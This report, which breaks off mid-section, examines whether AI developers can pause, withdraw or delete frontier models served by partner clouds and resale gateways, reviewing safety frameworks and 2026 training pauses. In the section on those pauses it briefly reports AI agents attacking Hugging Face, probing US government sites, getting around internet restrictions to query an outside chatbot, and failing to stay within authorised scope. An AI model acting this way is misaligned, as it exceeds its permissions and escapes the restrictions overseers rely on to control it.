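# Whether a developer can pause or withdraw a frontier model that partner clouds host

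## What pausing and withdrawing mean once another company serves the model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Several companies that build such models have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do if they find one. Some of these frameworks include a promise to stop. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that grades them, quotes one developer's framework, which mentions pausing development "when necessary" and, as a last resort, removing a model from the market or deleting it. The reviewers wanted more precise triggers for these steps. Another difficulty is that Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell other companies' models to their own customers, and in some of these arrangements the cloud company runs the model.

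Suppose a developer releases a model that all three clouds sell. Months later, the developer's testers find that the model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen, a capability that the developer's safety framework lists as a reason to halt deployment. The developer can shut down its own website and API without anyone's permission, but a bank that uses the model through Amazon may be unaffected. Whether the bank loses access depends on who runs the copy it uses, what the contract between the developer and the cloud allows, and what the developer meant by "halt".

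### How one model reaches its users

A trained model consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without any connection to the developer. Serving means running a model to answer customers' requests. The host of a copy is the company that operates the machines it runs on. A partner cloud is a cloud company that offers another developer's model to its own customers. In some important cases, the partner cloud is not in charge of the copy it sells.

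Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, is an example. Customers can buy it directly from Anthropic through an API (an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the model) or from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, which offers it through two services (AWS, 2026). On Amazon Bedrock, which offers many developers' models, AWS runs the software that turns a request into an answer. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs that software on AWS infrastructure, while AWS handles sign-in, access control and billing, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*. So a customer who buys Claude from Amazon may be using a copy run by either company.

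Anthropic says that the two routes draw on separate pools of computing capacity, and that customers can run work on both and switch over when one fails. This is sensible for customers who want no interruptions, but it means that a developer who closes one route to stop the model may only move traffic to the other. AWS also sells Fable 5.1 through Bedrock in more than one place, including GovCloud, a separate cloud region for US government and regulated customers.

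Google Cloud began offering Fable 5.1 on the same day (Google Cloud, *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, 2026). Anthropic notes that this platform was formerly called Vertex AI. Customers send requests to Google's addresses and don't have to maintain any servers, an arrangement Google Cloud calls a managed API. Larbi and Nardini (2026) describe Claude as supplying the reasoning and Google as supplying the infrastructure for Google Cloud's customers.

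Of the three clouds that sell Fable 5.1, Amazon and Google run copies of it, while Microsoft passes requests to Anthropic. On Microsoft Foundry, the company's catalogue of models, Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* offers two hosting options, and Anthropic operates the service under both. One uses Microsoft's Azure machines and covers some models from Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku lines. The other uses Anthropic's own infrastructure and covers every Claude model in the catalogue. Fable 5.1 belongs to none of those three lines, so Foundry customers can use it only through the second option.

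Many people never deal with a cloud directly because they use a product built on one, such as GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant from a Microsoft subsidiary. GitHub lists AWS, Anthropic and Google Cloud as hosts of the Claude models in Copilot, including Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1. Access to Fable 5 in Copilot ends only if GitHub removes the model or all three hosts stop serving it to GitHub. Even a developer's own products can depend on copies hosted by other companies. Anthropic's *Feature availability* lists Bedrock, Google's platform and Foundry among the services through which its coding tool, Claude Code, can reach a model.

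Resale gateways, which sell access to many developers' models through a single interface, add another layer. They buy that access from providers of their choice. OpenRouter explains in *Provider Routing* that its gateway by default chooses a provider for each request based on price, speed and reliability. If one provider stops serving a model, such a gateway has good reason to use another. LLM Gateway reported in *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended* that it had suspended the model over a usage-policy matter with Anthropic. To close off access completely, it shut its routes to both Anthropic and Bedrock and set its routing software to skip the model.

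### Five actions that "pause" can cover

Strictly, a pause is a stop to training, release or serving that is intended to be temporary. In practice, a promise to pause or halt can refer to any of five actions, and the number of companies that have to cooperate varies considerably between them.

| Action | Who must act | Is it reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back an unreleased model | The developer, and any cloud that has already received a copy for launch | Yes, by releasing the model |
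| Closing the model to new customers | Every company that signs up customers for it | Yes, easily |
| Suspending service | On each channel, whoever runs the copy or whoever passes requests to it | Yes, while the weights stay in place |
| Withdrawing the model permanently | Every seller and every operator, on every channel | Technically yes, until the holders delete the weights |
| Deleting the weights | Every company that holds a copy, backups included | No, unless a copy survives or someone trains the model again |

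Holding back a model is the least disruptive of these options, since no customer depends on it yet. It is also narrow, because the developer can keep training the model and using it internally. Clouds that run their own copies and sell a model on launch day must have received it beforehand, so the developer may not be the only company that has an unreleased model's weights.

Closing a model to new customers limits its spread without affecting existing use. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for responding to incidents with deployed models, describes a stricter measure called allowlisting, in which a developer keeps access open for named users and removes it for everyone else. Both measures depend on knowing who the users are. A gateway may count as one existing customer of a cloud while it signs up new users every day, so closing the model to new cloud customers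 would not stop the number of users from growing.

Suspension is probably what most people have in mind when they hear that a company has "pulled" a model. O'Brien and colleagues give a fictional example in which Company C offers a model through its API, and attackers find ways past its filters faster than the company can repair them. Company C considers keeping the model open to trusted customers but decides against it because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. It removes all access, strengthens its defences, tests them and restores the service. O'Brien and colleagues classify this as "full market removal", but it is a suspension because the company always meant to bring the model back. Suspension is easier for Company C because the example involves no partner cloud, so the company can act alone.

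Outsiders often cannot tell a suspension from a withdrawal while the model is unavailable. When a US government order in June 2026 led to the removal of Claude Fable 5 from every cloud, Vercel told its users in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know whether access would return. Access did return, which only required serving the weights again, and Amazon later announced that Fable 5 was back on Bedrock.

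A platform can intervene without stopping a model. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls that work while a model is running, lists four separate procedures that a platform should document: slowing down access, suspending a particular customer, retiring a particular version after notice, and terminating the platform itself. Suspending one abusive customer leaves the model in service for all the others. Retiring a version ends access to it, but a dangerous model would keep running during the notice period that gives customers time to move.

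Withdrawal means permanently ending access, through every channel, to a model that customers already use. It requires deciding what counts as the same model, a question that a brief suspension can leave aside. One set of weights can have two product names. AWS (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 as the same model as Claude Fable 5 without its safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, and offers it only to a small group of customers. A developer could withdraw the public product and leave the restricted one running, perhaps for good reasons, but the weights would still be in use. The question also arises for derived models, which someone has made by training another model further or copying from it. GitHub lists two models in Copilot, Raptor mini and Goldeneye, that Microsoft made by fine-tuning OpenAI models (training them further for a particular purpose). They run in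 an Azure environment that GitHub manages. A promise to withdraw an OpenAI model would need to specify whether it covers derived models like these.

Deletion is the most drastic of the five actions. O'Brien and colleagues call it decommissioning and include physically destroying equipment. They distinguish it from powering off, which cuts electricity to the machines that host the model but leaves the stored weights intact. Only deletion can prevent the developer, a cloud provider or a thief from running the model later, and only if it reaches every copy. It also destroys evidence, since investigators may need to run the model again to learn why it behaved dangerously. A developer could therefore have a good reason to withdraw a model but store its weights securely.

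### Right, means, motive and proof

A promise to stop is credible if the company that makes it can carry it out and would still choose, or be compelled, to do so when the time comes. Perez, a law professor, argues in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that the image of a kill switch leaves out most of what stopping a system requires. He describes stopping as an institutional practice that depends on who has the authority to stop a system as well as on what a button can interrupt. He had two language models sort some 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. In about 80 per cent of the 1,213 that he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, either the legal authority or the technical capacity was missing. The gap was mostly legal or institutional for informational and economic harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for systems that act on their own. The incidents cover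 AI of every sort, not only models on partner clouds, so the percentages can't be applied to those models. The distinction between authority and capacity still applies to them, and it provides two of the four tests for a promise to stop.

A developer passes the test of right if it is entitled to stop the model on a given channel. Its terms of service will usually settle this for its own API. On a partner cloud, it depends on a contract between the two companies, which may give the cloud rights that continue after the developer wants to stop selling. Microsoft, for instance, has its own licence to OpenAI's models, which gives it more than permission to resell a service. A developer fails the test if the cloud can lawfully refuse to stop because, say, its licence has three years left. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to write the power to restrict or remove a model into their contracts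 with users in advance, and to take special care where partners have access to the weights.

Whether a developer has the means to pause or withdraw a model depends on who can access the machines that run it. According to AWS's *Data protection*, each developer's model on Bedrock runs from a special account in every region where Bedrock operates. AWS's Bedrock team owns these accounts, and the developers have no access to them. After a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the software for running and training it into the accounts. The developer therefore cannot log in and turn the model off, and has to rely on AWS to do it. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers who train large models on rented hardware have a direct line to the cloud operator, who can then physically shut the machines down on request.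 A direct line would also help when a cloud serves the model. Without one, a developer could have a clear contractual right to a shutdown and still lack the means, because it might not be able to reach anyone with the necessary access outside working hours.

It is harder to tell from a document whether a developer would be willing to stop a model. O'Brien and colleagues list what discourages a company from shutting one down: damage to its reputation, financial losses, legal liability, and the risk that a less careful competitor takes its customers. These deterrents grow over time as customers build the model into their own products, because a sudden shutdown would break those products and, in some industries, could kill people. The two shutdowns they cite as precedents were easy because little depended on either model yet. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew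 its science model Galactica after three days. A partner cloud also has a reason to keep a model running, since it earns money from the same customers, and it may not share the developer's opinion of the danger. The clearest failure is when a developer has the right and the means to stop, finds the dangerous capability, and keeps selling the model because a rival would otherwise win the business.

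Proof requires that outsiders can verify a pause or withdrawal. A customer can check that a model no longer answers. LLM Gateway, for example, returned an error that described Fable 5 as deactivated. But that error is evidence about one public route on one day. A customer can't tell from it whether the host still runs the model for its own staff or for a government customer, or whether the weights still exist. On Bedrock even the developer is partly an outsider, because AWS gives it no access to the service's logs. Deletion is the hardest step to verify. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, considers weights that have reached only a limited group. Authorities might still prevent further spread, but verifying that nobody had made another copy "would be extremely difficult". A promise to delete a model therefore fails the test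 of proof if the public has only announcements from three clouds to rely on.

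## What developers have promised to stop

The worth of a commitment to halt depends on what finding triggers it, what the developer promises to do, who decides, what exceptions apply, and how easily the developer can rewrite it. In the opening example, testers find the dangerous capability months after release. If the developer has promised only to "delay" or to add safeguards before deployment, the promise doesn't clearly apply, because the model is already deployed. And if the promise lapses when a rival sells something similar, the developer may be free to do nothing.

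### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic used to have a fairly explicit commitment to stop. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, also covered models already in use. If a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic could supply, and temporary measures were not enough, Anthropic would "de-deploy" the model and offer a less capable one until the safeguards were ready. If the unsolved problem was protecting the weights from theft, it would delete them. Anthropic expected to need these measures rarely.

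Both commitments disappeared when Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current text, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. In it, Anthropic promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" in two situations, and both depend on its competitors:

- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then have a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk before it continues. The obligation ends if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
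- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It must then match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.

Neither promise covers the case in which a careless competitor is close behind. If Anthropic believes that a rival with weak safeguards is two months away from an equivalent model, it has not promised to delay, because it has no clear lead and its competitors aren't all careful. This situation is quite plausible, since OpenAI began rolling out its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, two days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1.

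"Highly capable" also has a narrow definition: a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automated research. A model that helps people make pathogens doesn't meet this definition. For that danger, Anthropic promises to maintain protections such as filters on dangerous requests, controls on who may use the model without those filters, and security for the weights. It does not promise to stop selling the model if these protections turn out to be inadequate. It writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the policy doesn't cover. Anthropic (2026) explains in the policy's version history that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but neither statement commits it to pausing.

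Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors, must explicitly approve only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on a comparison with the risks from other companies' models. The officer also reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. This review is the closest the policy comes to addressing partner clouds. The officer could use it to insist that each contract let Anthropic withdraw a model, but the policy doesn't require such a term.

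Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of all its publicly deployed models and explain whether the benefits justify those risks. Anthropic sets out no procedure for what would follow if a report concluded that they don't. It doesn't specify, for example, who would notify Amazon or how quickly access would end.

The board can change the policy after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. Anthropic issued four revisions between February and July 2026, most of them minor. More may follow, since its October roadmap includes a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

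### Whether the change was justified

When Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite, it said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Its main argument for dropping the pledge, given in the policy itself, is that the total risk from AI depends on every developer. If a careful company pauses while others continue, Anthropic argues, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

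The argument seems stronger for training and launching new models than for withdrawing an old one. A developer that stops training for a year may fall permanently behind, whereas one that withdraws a model loses revenue and some customers but can still sell the previous model and continue its research. Withdrawal would do little good if a rival already sold an equally dangerous model without safeguards, but Anthropic could have kept a withdrawal commitment with an exception for that case. It removed the whole provision instead.

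Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who takes significant responsibility for the change, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic gave people the impression it was binding itself to pause unilaterally. A critic replied in the comments that the old text had been very clear about when Anthropic would pause, and called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one a "massive" change.

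Karnofsky is right that a promise was never fully binding if the promiser could rewrite it. But as the critic points out, outsiders could tell whether Anthropic had broken the old rule by comparing a published test result with the published rule. To check the new rule, they would need to know how close every competitor is to a highly capable model and what Anthropic believes about that.

Anthropic's chief executive has since made a broader promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a general pause on AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes AI can be built safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects Anthropic to notice that it was wrong and then stop. The promise includes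 no test, so it would be hard to show that Anthropic had broken it.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability and during development for one with "Critical" capability, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI is to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's management decides. OpenAI's framework, too, has an exception for competition. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, on conditions that include announcing the change.

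OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) advertised stronger requirements for reducing risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the new version, finds the framework's structure more sensible than before. But the critique objects that OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

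OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how the Critical level works in practice. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have Critical abilities in cyberattack. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), some training and testing of Astra continued under stricter security, but a significant number of tasks had to wait until OpenAI moved them to better protected systems. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also reported a slower release. OpenAI launched Astra less than a month later. The Critical finding led to a partial stop and then a restricted launch, which is much less than "halt" suggests.

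OpenAI can reassess a released model when new evidence appears, according to The Decoder, but reassessing a model doesn't commit the company to withdrawing it. The framework may also change. OpenAI wrote in August that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training and deployment together, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing a new version.

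Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also focuses on the decision to release. The third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model without safeguards could cause severe harm. When a model reaches one, a governance body within the company must find the safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) adequate before external release. This gives Google a clear point at which to refuse a launch, but it helps less if the safety case was sound at launch and someone finds a way around the safeguards months later.

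### The clouds' own promises

Microsoft and Amazon both develop models as well as hosting other companies', and both published frameworks in February 2025. In its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Amazon promised not to deploy models above certain risk thresholds without appropriate safeguards, but this covers only frontier models that Amazon developed, so it excludes Claude on Amazon Bedrock. Microsoft made a broader promise in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it couldn't sufficiently mitigate. Selling another company's model might count as deployment. However, the promise depends on Microsoft's assessments of its own most advanced models, so it gives little reason to expect Microsoft to stop selling one of Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

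Anthropic's policy covers Claude on Bedrock, but AWS, not Anthropic, can log in to the accounts where the model runs. Amazon's own halt commitment doesn't apply to Claude. If Anthropic decided to stop the model, AWS might well cooperate for contractual, legal or reputational reasons, but it has not promised to do so in its safety framework.

### What stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work several times in 2026. The first stop came after an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. OpenAI restricted the use of its models in its own research systems, then announced further pauses in August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes OpenAI telling reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI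 also cited its findings about Astra. On 31 August, Anthropic described its own stops in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

OpenAI paused again in late September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI attributing the pause to a different incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra, because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

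Anthropic's pause of 30 November had no such trigger. Amodei called it a proactive step, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

| Developer and date | What stopped | For how long | Were copies on partner clouds involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet | OpenAI soon restored limited use, then cleared other tasks one by one | No |
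| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | No |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | No end date announced; OpenAI first wanted to test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment | No |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | No sign of it; the stops concerned training and testing |
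| OpenAI, late September | Training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use" for its most capable models | Until OpenAI had fixed the fault and tested further; no confirmed end date | OpenAI's statement leaves this open |
| OpenAI, reported 28 September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date | Unknown; no public customers yet |
| Anthropic, 30 November | General release of new advanced models, and early training of the next one | Six weeks for the training; no stated end for the release pause | Only future launches |

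None of these is a confirmed withdrawal of a model that customers were using. tbreak, a regional technology site, reported that the August pause covered only training and that OpenAI was still serving customers from its systems in the United Arab Emirates.

The September pause is harder to classify. Inference is running a trained model, and tool use means letting it search the web, execute code or operate other software. A customer on Azure who asks a model to search the web is using inference with tools, so OpenAI's statement, read literally, could cover customers. OpenAI added the words "defined broadly", which weakens the case for a narrow reading. Astra was also on sale by then, and OpenAI had announced that it would reach customers through Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock.

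The context suggests that OpenAI meant its own research. The sentence comes from its account of a failed training run, and it appears alongside training and evaluation, both internal activities. Before resuming, OpenAI had to fix a gap in the network controls around its training systems, a gap with no obvious connection to a copy of Astra on Amazon's machines. In July, OpenAI had explicitly limited a similar pause to its "research clusters". Condon describes the September decision as a pause in training. The most likely interpretation is that models on partner clouds kept running. OpenAI could have settled the question by naming the products and channels the pause covered.

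### What an early stop shows about a later one

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the best evidence from 2026 that a frontier developer will accept a commercial loss for safety. OpenAI found a problem weeks before the planned launch and cancelled the launch. It also wrote that it would not resume training the model from the 20 September incident, even though training had correctly penalised the behaviour. These decisions make it more believable that OpenAI would act on a bad finding about a released model.

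The pauses don't show that a developer would bear the cost of withdrawing a model. A developer that cancels a launch forgoes future revenue, but its existing models continue to bring in money. When it withdraws a model, it breaks its customers' products and may owe them something. Amodei did write of "costly delays", and OpenAI claimed that its September pause put it at a serious competitive disadvantage, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*. Yet Anthropic's share price rose on the news of its November pause, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). Investors might react very differently if the company switched off a model that provided a large part of its income.

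The pauses are also weak evidence of whether a developer has the right and the means to pause a model that partner clouds host. A developer doesn't need a cloud's consent to stop training on systems that it controls. Stopping can be slow even on those systems. In August OpenAI announced that staff should pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a critical security breach within 30 minutes of an alert. On 20 September the training run did not stop automatically, although OpenAI had expected it to, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. If three clouds host a model, the same uncertainty could arise at the developer and at each cloud, and each company might wait for another to decide.

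If a developer cancels a launch, clouds that received the weights to prepare for it may also still have copies. Whether Microsoft had any rights over the unreleased GPT-6.1 Astra depends on its licence from OpenAI.

Almost everything known about the 2026 pauses comes from the companies that paused. Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at the University of Cambridge, called OpenAI's August announcement "the case for safety by press release", tbreak reports. After Anthropic's November announcement, Webtekno wrote that it was unclear whether OpenAI's September pause was still in force. Outsiders can check whether a public model answers requests, but they have no comparable way to check whether a company has stopped training one.

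## Who holds the weights and who can switch the model off

To end access to a model, someone has to make the machines that run it refuse requests. In this section, "the switch" means the practical ability to do this, whether or not a contract permits it. A company may own the machines or have trained the model and still not have the switch.

### Two ways to buy Claude from Amazon

On Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs Claude in accounts that Anthropic can't enter. AWS says it puts a "deep copy" of the developer's "inference and training software" into these accounts, but doesn't mention weights. It must store the weights where its machines can read them, but it doesn't say whether they are in the same accounts or how many copies it makes.

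The catalogue doesn't show how many copies there were either. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, a technical description from the model's launch in June 2026, listed more than 30 regions, each a group of data centres in one area, from which customers could send requests. Customers could keep a request within the region only in Northern Virginia and Stockholm. From the others, AWS could forward requests to another region, in many cases anywhere in the world. So AWS probably didn't keep a copy in every region, but it may well have kept copies in more than two.

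Anthropic also sees little of what Bedrock customers do with Claude. AWS processes their data and doesn't share it with Anthropic, according to AWS's *Claude Platform*. Some developers require human review of how customers use their models, but AWS does the reviews itself and doesn't show the developer the content, according to AWS's *Data retention*. AWS also limits what its own staff can see, which its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* calls "zero operator access", and may rely on automated checks for misuse. If a Bedrock customer started using Claude to design a pathogen, AWS would be better placed than Anthropic to notice, and Anthropic might not learn of the evidence that should make it stop the model. But the review requirement shows that a developer can attach conditions when it gives a cloud its model, and these could include a duty to stop the model on request.

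Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS, so it can stop a model there without asking Amazon's engineers. This makes the platform better than Bedrock for a developer that wants to withdraw a model. AWS describes the platform as a third-party offering, but customers still sign in with AWS credentials, so AWS could presumably also end access by refusing to accept them.

If Anthropic wanted to fix a dangerous model with a new safeguard instead of withdrawing it, the fix might also reach customers later on Bedrock than on Claude Platform on AWS. New features typically arrive on Claude Platform on AWS the same day as on Anthropic's own API, whereas Bedrock follows Amazon's release schedule.

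The company whose machines host a model may not be the one that operates it. For customer workspaces created since 18 September 2026, Anthropic runs the platform on AWS infrastructure. For older workspaces, it may run the model elsewhere. Yet AWS's *Build AI agents that scale* describes the platform as processing data outside the "AWS security boundary". The two descriptions are compatible if the boundary encloses only the systems AWS operates, rather than every machine it owns.

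### Google, Microsoft and OpenAI's models

Google runs the copies of Claude that it sells on the platform formerly called Vertex AI, so it can refuse requests to them. It is unclear whether Anthropic's staff can enter the environment where Google runs Claude, or whether they can disable the model from outside. Google's description of the service as "managed" doesn't show which company could end it in an emergency.

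In Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic operates every copy of Claude, including those on Microsoft's Azure machines, so it should be able to stop them itself. Microsoft could remove Claude from its catalogue or stop passing requests to Anthropic, but neither step would disable the copies on Anthropic's own infrastructure. It is unclear whether Microsoft's staff could read or copy the weights stored on Azure.

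Microsoft has much more control over OpenAI's models on Azure. Microsoft's documentation has long described the models as running in its own Azure environment, separately from OpenAI's services. If OpenAI shut down its API, the copies on Azure would keep running until Microsoft stopped them. Microsoft also has a licence to OpenAI's models, so it may be entitled to refuse a request to stop them. It is unclear whether OpenAI's engineers have any access to the Azure service, for example to help with faults.

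OpenAI's models are also available on Bedrock. AWS's rule that developers have no access to its deployment accounts makes no exception for OpenAI. Unless the two companies have agreed otherwise, OpenAI, like Anthropic, can ask AWS to stop a model there but can't stop it alone. Withdrawing GPT-6 Astra would then require action from OpenAI, Microsoft and AWS.

### From the notice to the last running session

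If the dangerous model in the pathogen example were Fable 5 and Anthropic decided to withdraw it, Anthropic could shut off access through its own API, Claude Platform on AWS and Claude in Foundry. On Bedrock and Google's platform, it would have to send a notice and wait for the cloud provider to act.

The notice might go to a sales manager instead of the engineer on duty. The cloud's lawyers may want to see evidence first, and Anthropic may hesitate to send it, because a detailed account of how the model helps make a pathogen is itself dangerous. If the notice named only Fable 5, the cloud could leave Claude Mythos 5, the version without the safety classifiers, running. Outsiders could see a delay in the public service, because Fable 5 would stop answering on Anthropic's API while it still answered on Bedrock. The removal of Fable 5 in June 2026 is the best evidence of how long such delays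 last.

AWS could start by removing Fable 5 from its catalogue, but accounts that had already enabled the model might still be able to use it. According to AWS's *Model access*, when someone first uses a model sold through AWS Marketplace, Amazon's software shop, Bedrock tries to enable it for the whole account. Everyone in the account can then use the model without permission to buy from Marketplace. A tester could check whether the removal affected existing customers by trying the model from an account that had already enabled it and from a new one.

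Ordinary access ends when Bedrock rejects every request for the model. At launch, customers could reach Fable 5 through two sets of addresses. One set accepted four names for the model: a basic name, one for routing within the United States, one for routing within Europe, and one for routing worldwide. AWS would have to block every name in every region, because software using any name it missed would continue to work.

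Testing for such a gap takes little effort, but testers should ask harmless questions. Fable 5 has filters for dangerous requests about biology and cybersecurity. When a filter blocks a request, Bedrock returns the standard code for success along with a note that the model refused. A tester who asked about pathogens could mistake this refusal for proof that AWS had switched the model off.

Blocking new requests may not immediately end work already under way. AWS advertised Fable 5 as able to work on its own for days. Such an agent usually sends the model a long series of requests, so it would fail at its next step if the operator checked every request, but it could continue if the operator checked only when a session began. On Claude Platform on AWS, an agent session can run for up to six hours without user input before the customer has to confirm access again. The equivalent service on Anthropic's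 own platform has no such limit. Customers can also submit large batches of requests to run later, and the operator has to cancel those as well.

Stopping a session doesn't necessarily stop everything the agent started. Some customers run the agent's tools on their own machines, where a program the agent has already started can continue without the model. An abrupt stop could also leave a database half-converted or a payment half-made, so the operator might prefer to let current tasks finish. But that would also let an agent finish helping someone make a pathogen. Outsiders would see little of this, though the customer might notice in its records or on its bill that activity continued after the announced cut-off time.

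Reserved capacity, which a customer books for a fixed period, can make a model harder to withdraw. The host may manage it separately from the public service and may be reluctant to take it away from a customer who has committed to pay for it. AWS didn't offer reserved capacity for Fable 5 at launch, so this problem didn't arise for that model on Bedrock. With a model that has it, the public service could refuse all requests while a few large customers kept their access. A developer paid according to usage might notice that it was still being paid. The public would probably learn of the continued access only if one of the companies disclosed it.

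Resale gateways usually don't hold the weights of models like Claude, so they lose access once all their suppliers stop serving the model. If a gateway still returns answers under a withdrawn model's name, one of its suppliers may still be serving the model by mistake. The gateway could also have switched to a different model without changing the name, so a tester would need to find out which supplier answered.

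### Derived models and leftover copies

Whether a derived model still works after the original is withdrawn depends on how its maker built it. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts some or all of the original weights and produces a complete new set, which can run without the original. A cheaper method trains a small add-on, often called an adapter, that works only with the original weights. The adapter becomes useless if the host removes the original everywhere, but the host may keep the original running for customers with adapters after it leaves the catalogue.

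In distillation, a developer trains a second model to imitate the first model's answers. The second model contains none of the original weights, so deleting every copy of the original does not affect it, but it may have learned part of the dangerous capability. A promise to withdraw "the model" could cover a fine-tuned copy without much dispute, but would need to mention distilled models explicitly.

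On Bedrock, AWS also runs the training software, so a developer depends on AWS to report which customised versions of its model exist. GitHub's Raptor mini and Goldeneye show that a derived model can be one company further from the developer. If OpenAI withdrew the original models and Microsoft complied, someone at GitHub might still have to shut these two down. Testing whether the original model's name still works wouldn't detect them, because they have different names.

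A cloud that has stopped serving a model may still have copies of its weights in each region that ran it, in backups, on machines engineers used for testing, and in a package the developer delivered before launch. Someone could later restore a forgotten copy by accident, and customers would have had no sign that it existed.

To show that it had deleted a model's weights, a host could compare its record of every copy made with its record of every copy destroyed. This comparison would miss any copy that was never recorded, such as one an engineer made for a test. An auditor could inspect the systems directly. A developer that held the encryption keys could also destroy the keys to make stored copies unreadable, although this wouldn't affect a copy that someone had already decrypted. Without such measures, Anthropic would have to rely on AWS's assurance that the weights on Bedrock had been deleted.

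### Models on isolated government networks

A model running on the US military's isolated networks is the extreme case of one that its developer can't reach. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to deploy models on the US government's classified networks. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used a version of Claude called Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners since March 2025.

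In March 2026, after a dispute over contract terms, the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The department argued in part that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. In its reply, Anthropic was unusually explicit about what a developer can't do to a model after delivering it.

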